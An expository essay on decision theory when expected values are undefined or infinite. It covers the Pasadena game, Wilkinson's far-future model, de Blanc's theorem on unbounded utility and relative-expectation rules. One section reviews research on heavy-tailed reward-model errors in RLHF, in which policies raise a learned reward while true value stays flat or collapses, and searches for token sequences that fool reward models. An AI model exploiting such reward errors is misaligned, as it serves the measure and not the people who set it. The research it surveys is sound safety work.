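# What an agent should do when its own value estimates are undefined or diverge

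## When an expected value does not exist

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) should choose when it cannot be sure how its options will turn out. The best-known rule ranks options by expected value. The expected value of a gamble, meaning an option described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities, is the sum of those payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 10 with probability 1/4 and loses 2 with probability 3/4 has an expected value of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. An agent following the rule prefers this bet to a certain payoff of 0.9 but prefers a certain payoff of 1.1 to the bet.

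An agent can maximize expected value only if the expected value exists, and for some gambles it doesn't. Philosophers have proposed several ways of choosing among such gambles. Engineers who build learning systems face a similar-looking problem, in which the expected value exists but the system's learned estimate of it grows far beyond any value it could have. In both cases the agent can't rely on its numbers to decide what to do, but because the causes differ, a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

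### The St. Petersburg and Pasadena games

The oldest example is a dice game with rapidly growing prizes, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in a letter of September 1713. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Cramér replaced the dice with a coin in 1728, and the puzzle is named after the St. Petersburg journal in which Daniel Bernoulli wrote about it in 1738. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If heads first comes up on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ. The probability of that outcome is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit.

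Every possible payoff is finite, but the average payoff is infinite, so under the expected-value rule an agent should pay any finite price for one play. Yet half of all players win only 2, and three quarters win no more than 4.

Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli both answered that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot of it. That solves the problem for the original cash prizes, but Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back. Modern authors therefore state the payoffs directly in units of value to the player, as this section does below.

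In 2004 the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game, which uses the same coin but changes the payoffs. If heads first comes up on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | St. Petersburg payoff | Payoff × probability | Pasadena payoff | Payoff × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
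| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 32/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 64 | 1 | −32/3 | −1/6 |

### How the order of adding changes the total

Adding down the last column gives the alternating harmonic series, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …. The running total goes 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, 0.78, and approaches the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2), about 0.69. The game has no expected value, even though this sum converges.

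But suppose someone adds the same numbers in another order, taking one positive term and then two negative ones:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term of the original series still appears exactly once. Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it turns 1 − 1/2 into 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 into 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 into 1/10, so the series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − …. Each term is half the corresponding term of the original, so the total is half of ln 2, about 0.35.

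Taking two positive terms to each negative one pushes the total the other way:

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …

The rearranged series sums to one and a half times ln 2, about 1.04. The original series sums to ln 2, and the half-size series 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + … sums to half of that. Adding the two series with equal denominators lined up cancels the terms at 1/2 and 1/6, combines the two negatives at 1/4 into −1/2 and those at 1/8 into −1/4, and so on. The result is the rearranged series.

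In general, taking p positive terms for every q negative ones gives a total of ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q). Taking one positive term for every four negative ones makes the game's value zero, and taking one for every five makes it slightly negative.

Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that the terms of a series of this kind can be reordered to give any total, not only those this formula produces. A total of 10, for example, comes from adding positive terms until the running total passes 10 (about 68 million terms the first time), then adding negative terms until it falls below 10, and repeating these two steps. Enough terms always remain to cross 10 again, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. Each overshoot is no larger than the term that caused it, and the terms shrink towards zero, so the running total converges to 10. A variant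 of the method drives the total to plus or minus infinity.

An infinite sum converges absolutely if it would still have a finite total after every minus sign became a plus, in which case the order of the terms doesn't affect the total. It converges conditionally if it settles on a number in the listed order but would have an infinite total without the minus signs, and then the total depends on the order. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, require absolute convergence, so a gamble has an expected value in the strict sense only if the sum of probability times size of payoff, ignoring signs, is finite. The Pasadena game does not meet this condition.

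The St. Petersburg game fails that test too, so the two games need a finer distinction. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham makes this distinction by adding up gains and losses separately. If the gains sum to infinity and the losses to something finite, the expected value is infinite. If the losses sum to infinity and the gains to something finite, it is minus infinity. If both sums are infinite, no single total holds for every order of adding, so the expected value is undefined.

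Nover and Hájek use an example to argue against simply decreeing that the order of the tosses is the right order for calculating the expected value. Someone writes the payoff for each outcome on a card, one card per outcome, then drops the stack and puts the cards back in a different order. Nobody would think the game has changed, since the cards still carry the same payoffs for the same outcomes. Yet a player who calculates the expected value by going through the stack from the top may now get a different number.

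An agent that relies on expected value alone cannot rank the Pasadena game against any certain payoff. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares the game with a certain payoff of 100. The game's expected value is undefined, so it is neither above nor below 100, and the agent may choose either option. The same would be true if the certain payoff were a million or a loss of a million. The agent also has no basis for preferring what Nover and Hájek called the Altadena game, a version that pays one unit more however the coin lands.

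Coins and alternating signs are not essential to the problem. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, puts beside the Pasadena game a gamble that can pay any real number v, positive or negative, with probability density

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²)).

This is a Cauchy distribution. Its curve is also named after Maria Agnesi, an eighteenth-century Italian mathematician, and Alexander (2012) discussed it as a topic for decision theorists in *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi*. The curve has a single hump, symmetric about zero, with half of the probability between −1 and 1. The trouble comes from its tails, which statisticians call heavy because they shrink so slowly. A payoff above 10 or below −10 has a probability of about 6 per cent, and each further tenfold increase in size makes the payoff only about ten times less likely.

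For a continuous gamble, the expected value is an integral of payoff times probability density instead of a sum. In the Agnesi game, gains up to 1,000 contribute about 2.2 to that integral, and gains up to a million contribute about 4.4. The contribution grows slowly but without limit, and the losses contribute equal negative amounts. If gains and losses are cut off at the same distance from zero, the result stays at zero as that distance grows. If the cutoff for gains is always twice as far out as the cutoff for losses, the result approaches ln 2/π, about 0.22. The result therefore depends on the choice of cutoffs, just as it depended on the order of the cards in the earlier example.

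### Is the Pasadena problem well posed?

Nover and Hájek (2004) argued in *Vexing expectations* that their Pasadena game is more paradoxical than the St. Petersburg game. Expected-value reasoning gives an unwelcome answer for St. Petersburg but none for Pasadena, even though a person offered the Pasadena game still has to accept or decline.

The two later gave a reason, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for taking the St. Petersburg answer seriously. If the bank calls the game off and pays nothing when heads has not appeared by the tenth toss, the shortened game is worth 10. If the bank waits until the eleventh toss, it is worth 11, and so on. The full game never pays less than any shortened one, so it must be worth at least 10, at least 11, and at least any other finite number. No similar argument works for the Pasadena game. Its shortened versions are worth 1, 0.5, 0.83,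 0.58 and so on, and the full game is not reliably better or worse than any of them, because the outcomes they leave out include losses as well as gains.

Nover and Hájek also considered and rejected three ways of removing the problem: declaring one order of adding privileged, confining decision theory to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and insisting that value has an upper and a lower bound.

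Mark Colyvan replied two years later in *No Expectations* (2006). He took the paradox to expose a limitation of standard decision theory that dominance reasoning could largely overcome. Dominance reasoning means preferring an option that does better however the world turns out. According to Hájek and Nover's *Perplexing expectations* (2006), he also held that the question whether to play the Pasadena game is "ill-posed". On this view, asking for the game's expected value is a little like asking for the last digit of pi, and the theory has not failed by leaving the question open.

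Hájek and Nover answered that the problem is well posed and the theory is incomplete. They conceded that the axioms behind current decision theory do not settle what the game is worth, and suggested that further axioms might. Both sides agree on the mathematics, and Hájek and Nover seem to be right that the problem is well posed, since the game's payoffs and probabilities are fully specified and a player can accept or decline it. The demand for a number may be ill-posed, but an agent can often choose well without one. It is also hard to deny that the current axioms are too weak. Sprenger and Heesen report that Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that a standard set of them allows an agent to prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game, which pays more on every outcome.

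*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell, 2025) has since given some support to their hope for further axioms by adding two principles to an orthodox set. Shifting or stretching all payoffs in the same way should leave the ranking of gambles unchanged, and turning every gain into an equal loss should reverse it. These principles give the Pasadena game a value of exactly ln 2, and Goodsell proves that they are consistent.

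Symmetry can determine the value of a related gamble even though its expected-value sum does not converge. The alternating St. Petersburg game pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with the usual probabilities. The sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …, whose running total alternates between −1 and 0. Suppose the game has some value V. Half the time, the first toss is heads and the player loses 2. The other half of the time, the player faces the same game again with every payoff multiplied by −2, which by symmetry must be worth −2V. So V = ½(−2) + ½(−2V) = −1 − V, which gives V = −1/2, the same value that follows from Goodsell's axioms. This result depends on the axioms, which include the assumption that any two gambles can be compared. Someone who thinks the Pasadena game has no value will want to question that assumption.

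In *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007), Alan Baker argued that decision theory gives too many answers for the Pasadena game rather than too few, and that the answer should depend on the order of the terms. He considered an alternating St. Petersburg game the real paradox, because the theory gives no answer for it even when the order is fixed.

It is hard to see why any one order of the outcomes should be privileged. The Pasadena game is described using successive coin tosses, but a single dart thrown at a line could produce the same payoffs and probabilities. Half of the line would be assigned to the payoff 2, a quarter to −2, an eighth to 8/3, and so on. The segments could be laid out in any arrangement, so no outcome would come before another.

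### Learned values and their ceiling

In all of these games, the agent is given every payoff and probability, so it has nothing to learn, and the difficulty lies in the sum. The position is usually the reverse in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program acts and receives a reward, which is a number. Its goal is a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. The value of a situation is the expected total of these discounted rewards. The program isn't given this value and has to learn to predict it. The part that makes the prediction is called the critic, and the prediction is a value estimate, often written Q.

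Discounting puts a ceiling on the true value. Suppose that every reward lies between −1 and 1 and that the discount factor is 0.99. The best possible future brings a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and its value is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The first hundred steps contribute about 63 of the maximum total of 100, and the first five hundred contribute about 99. The worst possible future is worth −100. Every true value therefore lies between −100 and 100, whatever the program does and however random its surroundings are, and an average of numbers in that range always exists. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the maximum to 1,000, which is still finite. Sprenger and Heesen point out that the expected value of any gamble exists if utility is bounded.

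The ceiling depends on the limit on rewards as much as on the discount factor. Discounting can keep the total finite over an endless future, but it can't fix a single reward whose expected value is undefined. For example, if the reward at one step were the payoff of the Pasadena game, multiplying it by 0.99 would leave its expected value undefined.

An agent's valuation can fail because the expected value is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game, or because it is undefined, as in the Pasadena and Agnesi games. More experience does not help when the value is undefined. Kenny Easwaran proved that if the Pasadena game is repeated endlessly, the average payoff will, with probability one, exceed any given number at some point and fall below any given number at another.

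The value may also be finite but hard to estimate from samples. Take a St. Petersburg game that the bank calls off after forty tosses. Its expected value is exactly 40, and half of that comes from plays lasting more than twenty tosses. In batches of a thousand plays, about 999 batches in every thousand will contain no such play. Anyone who averages the payoffs in one of those batches misses half the game's value and sees no sign of it in the data. More plays do help here, but the number needed may be impractical.

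Finally, the value may be finite, and even easy to work out by other means, while the learned estimate of it diverges because the learning rule is unstable. If each update makes the estimate's error 10 per cent larger, an error of 1 grows to nearly 14,000 after a hundred updates. More experience of the same kind can make this worse, since each new piece triggers another update. Suppose that the critic in the example above, with its ceiling of 100, outputs a value of 5,000. The fault must lie in the critic or in the way it learns, because no future in the task is worth that much, and unlucky sampling cannot push the average of totals that never exceed 100 above 100.

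## Where undefined values could arise outside thought experiments

Philosophers and computer scientists have given three arguments that undefined values could arise in real choices, even though nobody has ever offered a real Pasadena game and an agent that faces only ordinary gambles can rank them by expected value. One requires only a tiny probability of a Pasadena game, another starts from a model of the far future, and the third concerns an idealized artificial agent. Researchers who train language models have studied a related danger, in which the errors in a learned reward have heavy tails.

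### A tiny chance of a Pasadena game

Suppose an agent choosing a breakfast cereal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that someone will one day play a Pasadena game whose payoffs matter to the agent. Each term in the game's expected value is multiplied by a billionth, but neither the gains nor the losses have a finite sum. The expected value of choosing the cereal is therefore undefined, even if its other consequences have a finite expected value.

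The argument has three premises: someone could conceivably play such a game, anything conceivable deserves a probability above zero, and any probability above zero makes the whole option undefined. The third is arithmetic, but Wilkinson, who sets out the argument, gives two reasons to doubt the second.

One objection is that an agent's probabilities should reflect everything it knows, and it may know that nobody will ever play the game, perhaps because the enormous payoffs would break a law of physics. But the agent would have to be certain enough to give the game a probability of exactly zero, since a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would leave its value estimates undefined just as one in a billion would.

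The other reason seems better. It may be overconfident to rule out any particular outcome, such as a future worth more than some huge number, but that doesn't mean an agent must give some probability to every distribution over outcomes. A bell curve, for example, gives some chance of exceeding any level of value, yet its expected value is finite. So an agent can leave open how good or bad things might get and still give the Pasadena game a probability of zero.

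### Clusters of life in the far future

Wilkinson's own argument relies on a physical model rather than a mere possibility. He starts with three moral claims: a life matters equally whenever and wherever it occurs (Impartiality), an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains (Additivity), and the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

He then considers a time t so distant that present evidence gives us almost no specific information about what happens afterwards. Life might survive until then and, if so, may have spread into many separate clusters, around different stars or in different galaxies. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, clusters far enough apart will eventually be unable to affect each other, after which no single disaster can destroy them all.

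The model makes four further assumptions:

- Each cluster has the same chance per period of founding a new one, and the same chance of dying out, independently of the others.
- Founding a new cluster is at least as likely as dying out.
- The value arising in a year is proportional to the number of clusters that exist in it.
- The average year of a cluster's life is worth either some amount or exactly minus that amount, with probability 1/2 each.

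Statisticians call this a birth-and-death process. Its exact distribution is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler gamble that he calls the Aquila game, with probability density

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. The curve is symmetric about zero, like that of the Agnesi game, but its tails are much heavier. With b set to 1, a comes to about 0.21, and a payoff further than 10,000 from zero has a probability of about 0.8 per cent. In the Agnesi game the figure is about 0.006 per cent. Gains up to 1,000 contribute about 13 to the expected value of the Aquila game, and gains up to a million contribute about 413. The losses contribute equal negative amounts, so the expected value is undefined.

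The simplification hides the fact that the tails of the birth-and-death process match the Aquila game's only when clusters multiply and die out at exactly the same rate. If they multiply faster, they might never die out, which would make the total value infinite, and Wilkinson meant to set infinite outcomes aside. If they die out faster, the expected value is finite.

An agent that is uncertain about the birth and death rates can still get an infinite expectation without assuming that they balance exactly, as long as it spreads some probability over rates close to balance. If the death rate exceeds the birth rate by d, the expected number of cluster-years descending from one cluster is 1/d. An agent that considers all values of d between 0 and 0.01 equally likely has to average 1/d over that range, and the average is infinite.

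One of the three doubts about the model that Wilkinson answers is that growth may not be able to continue forever. The expansion that isolates the clusters also carries most galaxies out of reach, so settlers would eventually run out of places to go. He replies that nobody knows that growth must stop, and he mentions speculative physics in which civilizations create new universes. He adds that in the Aquila game, an infinite number of cluster-years has zero probability.

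Wilkinson accepts that some exotic event could perhaps destroy every cluster at once, but says that such events may also be physically impossible, and that an agent should give that possibility some weight. The overall gamble is then a mixture of the Aquila game and something else, and the value of that mixture is also undefined.

It is hard to believe that good and bad futures are exactly equally likely. The Skewed Aquila game accounts for this by using the same density with a₁ in place of a for positive values and a₂ for negative ones. A ratio a₁/a₂ above 1 tilts the game towards good futures, but the expected value remains undefined for any positive a₁ and a₂.

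The first two replies depend on mixing, so they work only if the cluster model deserves a probability above zero. The case for giving it one is stronger than it was for the Pasadena game, because cosmology provides some reason to take isolated clusters seriously. But the conclusion that no act is better than any other depends on the far tail of a speculative model, and someone could reasonably doubt a rule that gives such tails so much weight.

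### Wilkinson's five test cases

If the argument succeeds, an agent needs a rule that can rank options containing an Aquila game. Wilkinson proposes five cases for testing candidates.

| Case | The choice | The ranking Wilkinson wants |
|---|---|---|
| No Change | Two breakfast cereals, each followed by the same Aquila game | Equally good |
| Improving the Present | An Aquila game, or the same game with a fixed bonus s added to every outcome, for example by saving a child's life | The game with the bonus is better |
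| Improving the Future | Two Skewed Aquila games with the same b but different ratios a₁/a₂, for example with and without a campaign for better political institutions | The higher ratio is better |
| Reducing Extinction Risk | An Aquila or Skewed Aquila game with probability p, or the same game with a lower probability q; the value is 0 if it isn't played | Equal if the game is symmetric; p is better if it tilts towards good futures and worse if it tilts towards bad ones |
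| Multifarious Changes | Options that differ in the bonus, the tilt and the chance of survival at once | Some definite ranking, which depends on the numbers |

Expected value cannot rank any of these five pairs, including the two cereals. The last case is the hardest. Wilkinson thinks it is also the most realistic, because a measure against pandemics would cost money now, lower the risk of extinction and improve later lives. Philosophers have proposed other rules to replace expected value, and these differ in how many of the five pairs they can rank.

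### An agent that considers every computable world

Undefined values can also come from an agent's beliefs about how the world works. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, treats every environment that a computer program could produce as possible and gives simpler programs more weight. In two short papers, the mathematician Peter de Blanc examines agents of this type with unbounded utility functions, which put no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be.

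De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a computable utility function gives such an agent convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. A later version, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. It makes four assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability.
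- Some computable function gives a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities.
- Utility depends only on the agent's sequence of perceptions.
- A program can find perceptions whose utility is guaranteed to exceed any chosen number.

Under these assumptions, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

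The proof works because a short program can produce an enormous number. Suppose all programs are numbered, and let B(n) be the largest number output by any of the first n programs that finish. Given any computable function, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many n. By the second assumption, some computable function limits how fast the agent's probabilities can shrink. So for infinitely many n, there is an environment with a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/B(n). Each of these environments adds at least 1 to the expected utility, as each outcome of the St. Petersburg game does, so the sum can't converge.

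More experience never removes the problem, because for any history the agent has observed, some programs reproduce it exactly and then deliver an enormous utility. The agent's observations don't lower the probability of these programs.

Because this is a theorem, only its assumptions are open to doubt. De Blanc says perhaps the most questionable is that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. He lists four ways to avoid the result: a utility function that depends on more than perceptions, an uncomputable one, a smaller set of hypotheses, or bounded utility, which he considers perhaps the simplest. Real systems already restrict their hypotheses to some extent, since no program can hold AIXI's beliefs exactly and a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some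 of the possible environments. The theorem shows that widening the set of hypotheses an agent considers can make its values undefined, but because of these limits it doesn't show that this happens in any existing system.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies another gap in such an agent's beliefs. Some of its hypotheses stop producing predictions after a while, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. The missing probability can stand for the agent's death or for total ignorance about what follows.

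How the agent interprets missing probability matters even in a small example from the paper. At each step, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing probability is interpreted as death, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the risky action has a value of 2/3.

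To handle ignorance, the paper uses the Choquet integral, which for bounded utility gives the lowest expected value among all the ways of filling in the missing probability. The lowest reward in the example is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. This raises the risky policy's value from 2/3 to 4/3, above the safe policy's value.

The Choquet integral is always finite when utility is bounded, but it can be infinite when utility has no upper limit, so it doesn't remove de Blanc's problem. A finite value also doesn't guarantee that a best choice exists. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that first acts at step t receives a single, undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Acting at step 100 gets 0.99, but waiting one more step is always slightly better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists if utility is continuous, which roughly means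 that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility.

### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, provides a more practical case than the ideal agents and very long futures discussed so far. Developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, averaged over the new model's responses.

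Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The learned reward has a heavy tail if, under the original model, the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, for any chosen reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has a higher average reward than the one chosen and a KL divergence below the limit.

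Suppose that under the original policy a response earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that a new policy raises the probability of rewards above a million to one in 10,000. This adds at least 100 to the average reward. These responses have become 10¹⁴ times more likely, but they are still so rare that the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.003. If the tail were exponential, with probability e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 100 for the same change.

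When the heavy tail comes from the errors and the true value is light-tailed, the average reward of such policies can rise without limit while their true value stays no higher than the original model's. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is unbounded, relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

The expected values here are all defined, because the theorem assumes that the original model's average reward is finite and each policy in the construction has a finite average too. But these averages have no upper limit across policies, so an agent told to find the best policy is in a position more like that of the St. Petersburg player.

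Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text a language model works with), and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence from this search 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are decent evidence about how two reward models of that time score ordinary text, but no search could cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

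Later work has changed this picture in two ways, the first of which concerns how much harm heavy-tailed errors can do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the gap between a measure and the goal determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. In its example, large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, and selecting for ever higher scores drives the true value down to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the tail of the errors is somewhat lighter. How the errors relate to the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy their tail is.

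Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They first made the tails heavy deliberately, for example by raising scores to the eighth power, which leaves a score of 1 unchanged but turns 3 into 6,561. With the KL penalty, the reward used in training generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed. In another experiment, they trained a policy to search for token sequences that fool a reward model, and heavy tails appeared without being artificially introduced.

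The paper proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the change in likelihood and so penalizes extreme changes much more. In the numerical example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 23, compared with a KL divergence of 0.003. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the gain in reward finite for a class of heavy tails, but the proof does not cover tails as heavy as the Agnesi game's. In their experiments, the independent score mostly rose and levelled off instead of collapsing.

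Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But all their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. That can be a good reason for caution in choosing the top-scoring response, but it isn't evidence that average rewards are undefined.

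### What bounded rewards rule out

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that designers can prevent the problem. Bounded rewards and a discount factor keep the true value of every policy finite, as in the earlier example with a ceiling of 100. Because utility is then bounded, De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

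The reply is correct for systems that meet both conditions, and many do. For example, researchers training programs on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a bound can change the system's objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are known to have heavy tails. If its designers clip the reward, the agent is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for one that just reaches the limit.

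Discounting has a similar effect on the far future in Wilkinson's model. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/23,000 of a life today, which contradicts Impartiality. The expected value becomes finite because the agent gives the distant future almost no weight. If Wilkinson's moral claims and model are right, the designers' own expected value is still undefined because of the distant outcomes that the agent discounts.

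In a system with bounded, discounted rewards, diverging outputs from the critic are always estimation errors. If the outputs are sensible but the people in charge care about outcomes that the reward clips or discounts away, the problem is what they left out of the reward.

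## Relative expectation: comparing options by their difference

An agent can sometimes see that one option pays more than another without knowing what either is worth. In the Petrograd game, which Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008, the player wins one unit more than in the St. Petersburg game, however the coin lands. Both expected values are infinite, so an agent that compares only those values has no reason to prefer Petrograd. Such an agent also has no reason to prefer the Altadena game to the Pasadena game, because both expected values are undefined.

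### Colyvan's rule

Colyvan's Relative Expectation Theory changes the order of the calculation. The usual method adds up each option's payoffs and then subtracts one total from the other. Colyvan subtracts first, within each state (one way the world could turn out, such as the first heads coming on toss 3), and then adds. If state i has probability pᵢ, and options A and B pay aᵢ and bᵢ in that state, the relative expectation of A over B is

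RE(A, B) = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + p₃(a₃ − b₃) + …

The agent should choose A over B if this sum is positive. As with expected value, the sum is defined only if it is the same whatever order its terms are added in. If both options have finite expected values, the sum equals the expected value of A minus that of B.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Petrograd − St. Petersburg | Altadena − Pasadena |
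|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | −1 − (−2) = 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 11/3 − 8/3 = 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 17 − 16 = 1 | −3 − (−4) = 1 |

The difference is 1 in every state, so in both comparisons the relative expectation is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The large payoffs cancel within each state before the summation. An agent holding a ticket for the Pasadena game should therefore be willing to pay any amount less than 1 to swap it for an Altadena ticket.

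Dominance reasoning gives the same two rankings, but it stops working as soon as the better game does worse in a single state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Petrogradskij game, which is the Petrograd game except that it pays one unit less than St. Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 100. Neither game now dominates the other state by state, but the relative expectation is 1 − 1/2⁹⁹, which is almost exactly 1. (The Encyclopedia gives 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, which would be right if the two games paid the same on that toss.)

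Bartha's *Making Do Without Expectations* (2016) offers a rival theory that uses ratios. It aims to close value gaps, which are pairs of options that a decision rule neither ranks nor treats as equal, in cases where the right choice is obvious. To place the Petrograd game, the agent compares it with a lottery between the St. Petersburg game and a game that always pays two units more than St. Petersburg. If the agent is indifferent when the lottery gives each game a probability of 1/2, Petrograd lies halfway between them. Colyvan's rule implies the same halfway point, but Bartha's theory takes the agent's preference as an input. Meacham objects that the theory therefore can't determine what an agent should choose from payoffs and probabilities alone, which seems a serious drawback for an agent that doesn't yet know what to prefer.

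### Where matching by state fails

Meacham lists three kinds of choice that Colyvan's rule can't settle. In the first, the agent's choice affects the probabilities of the states. Suppose someone can take a big or a small bet on a coin that Smith will toss. The big bet wins 2 on tails and loses 2 on heads, and the small bet wins or loses 1. Smith will toss a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time if she takes the big bet, and a fair coin if she takes the small one.

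The big bet has an expected value of 2/3 and the small bet has an expected value of 0, so ordinary expected value theory favors the big bet. Colyvan's formula can't compare them, because it requires a single probability for tails, and tails has a probability of 2/3 under one option and 1/2 under the other. A rule meant to extend expected value theory should still cover the cases that theory already handles.

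The second, more surprising failure occurs when the Altadena and Pasadena games use separate coins. Each game has the same payoffs and probabilities as before, but a state must now specify both the toss n on which the Pasadena coin first lands heads and the toss m on which the Altadena coin does. That state has a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵐ.

In the states where the Pasadena coin lands heads on its first toss, the Pasadena game pays 2. If the Altadena coin first lands heads on toss m and m is odd, Altadena pays 2ᵐ/m + 1, and the state adds roughly 1/(2m) to the relative expectation. If m is even, the state subtracts roughly 1/(2m). Over these states alone, the additions and the subtractions each sum to infinity, so the relative expectation is undefined. Yet it is hard to see why using a second coin should make the Altadena game less attractive.

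Colyvan and Hájek later suggested pairing states that have equal probabilities, so that heads on the third toss of one coin is paired with heads on the third toss of the other. Meacham replies that nothing forces an agent to describe the states that way. The suggestion also fails if one coin is very slightly biased, because the probabilities then no longer match, and a bias too small to measure shouldn't determine whether an agent can rank two games.

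The last case where relative expectation fails is the choice between playing the Pasadena game and doing nothing. Doing nothing pays 0 in every state, so the difference between the options is the Pasadena payoff, and the sum of the probability-weighted payoffs still depends on the order of the terms. Meacham considers this a milder problem than the other two, because it isn't clear what the right answer is.

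### Matching payoffs by rank

The first two failures come from pairing payoffs that occur in the same state. Meacham's repair pairs them by rank instead. Imagine laying out a gamble's payoffs from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, giving each payoff a length equal to its probability. The gamble's quantile function, Q, gives the payoff at each point on that line. In the St. Petersburg game, for example, Q(0.25) is 2 and Q(0.66) is 4. The new relative expectation is the area between the two quantile functions, with a minus sign wherever B pays more:

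RE(A, B) = ∫₀¹ (Q_A(x) − Q_B(x)) dx

Applied to the two bets on Smith's coin, the formula gives:

| Part of the line | Length | Big bet | Small bet | Difference × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | −2 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The total is 2/3, the same as the difference between the expected values. The formula now uses each bet's own probabilities, so tails no longer has to have the same probability in both bets.

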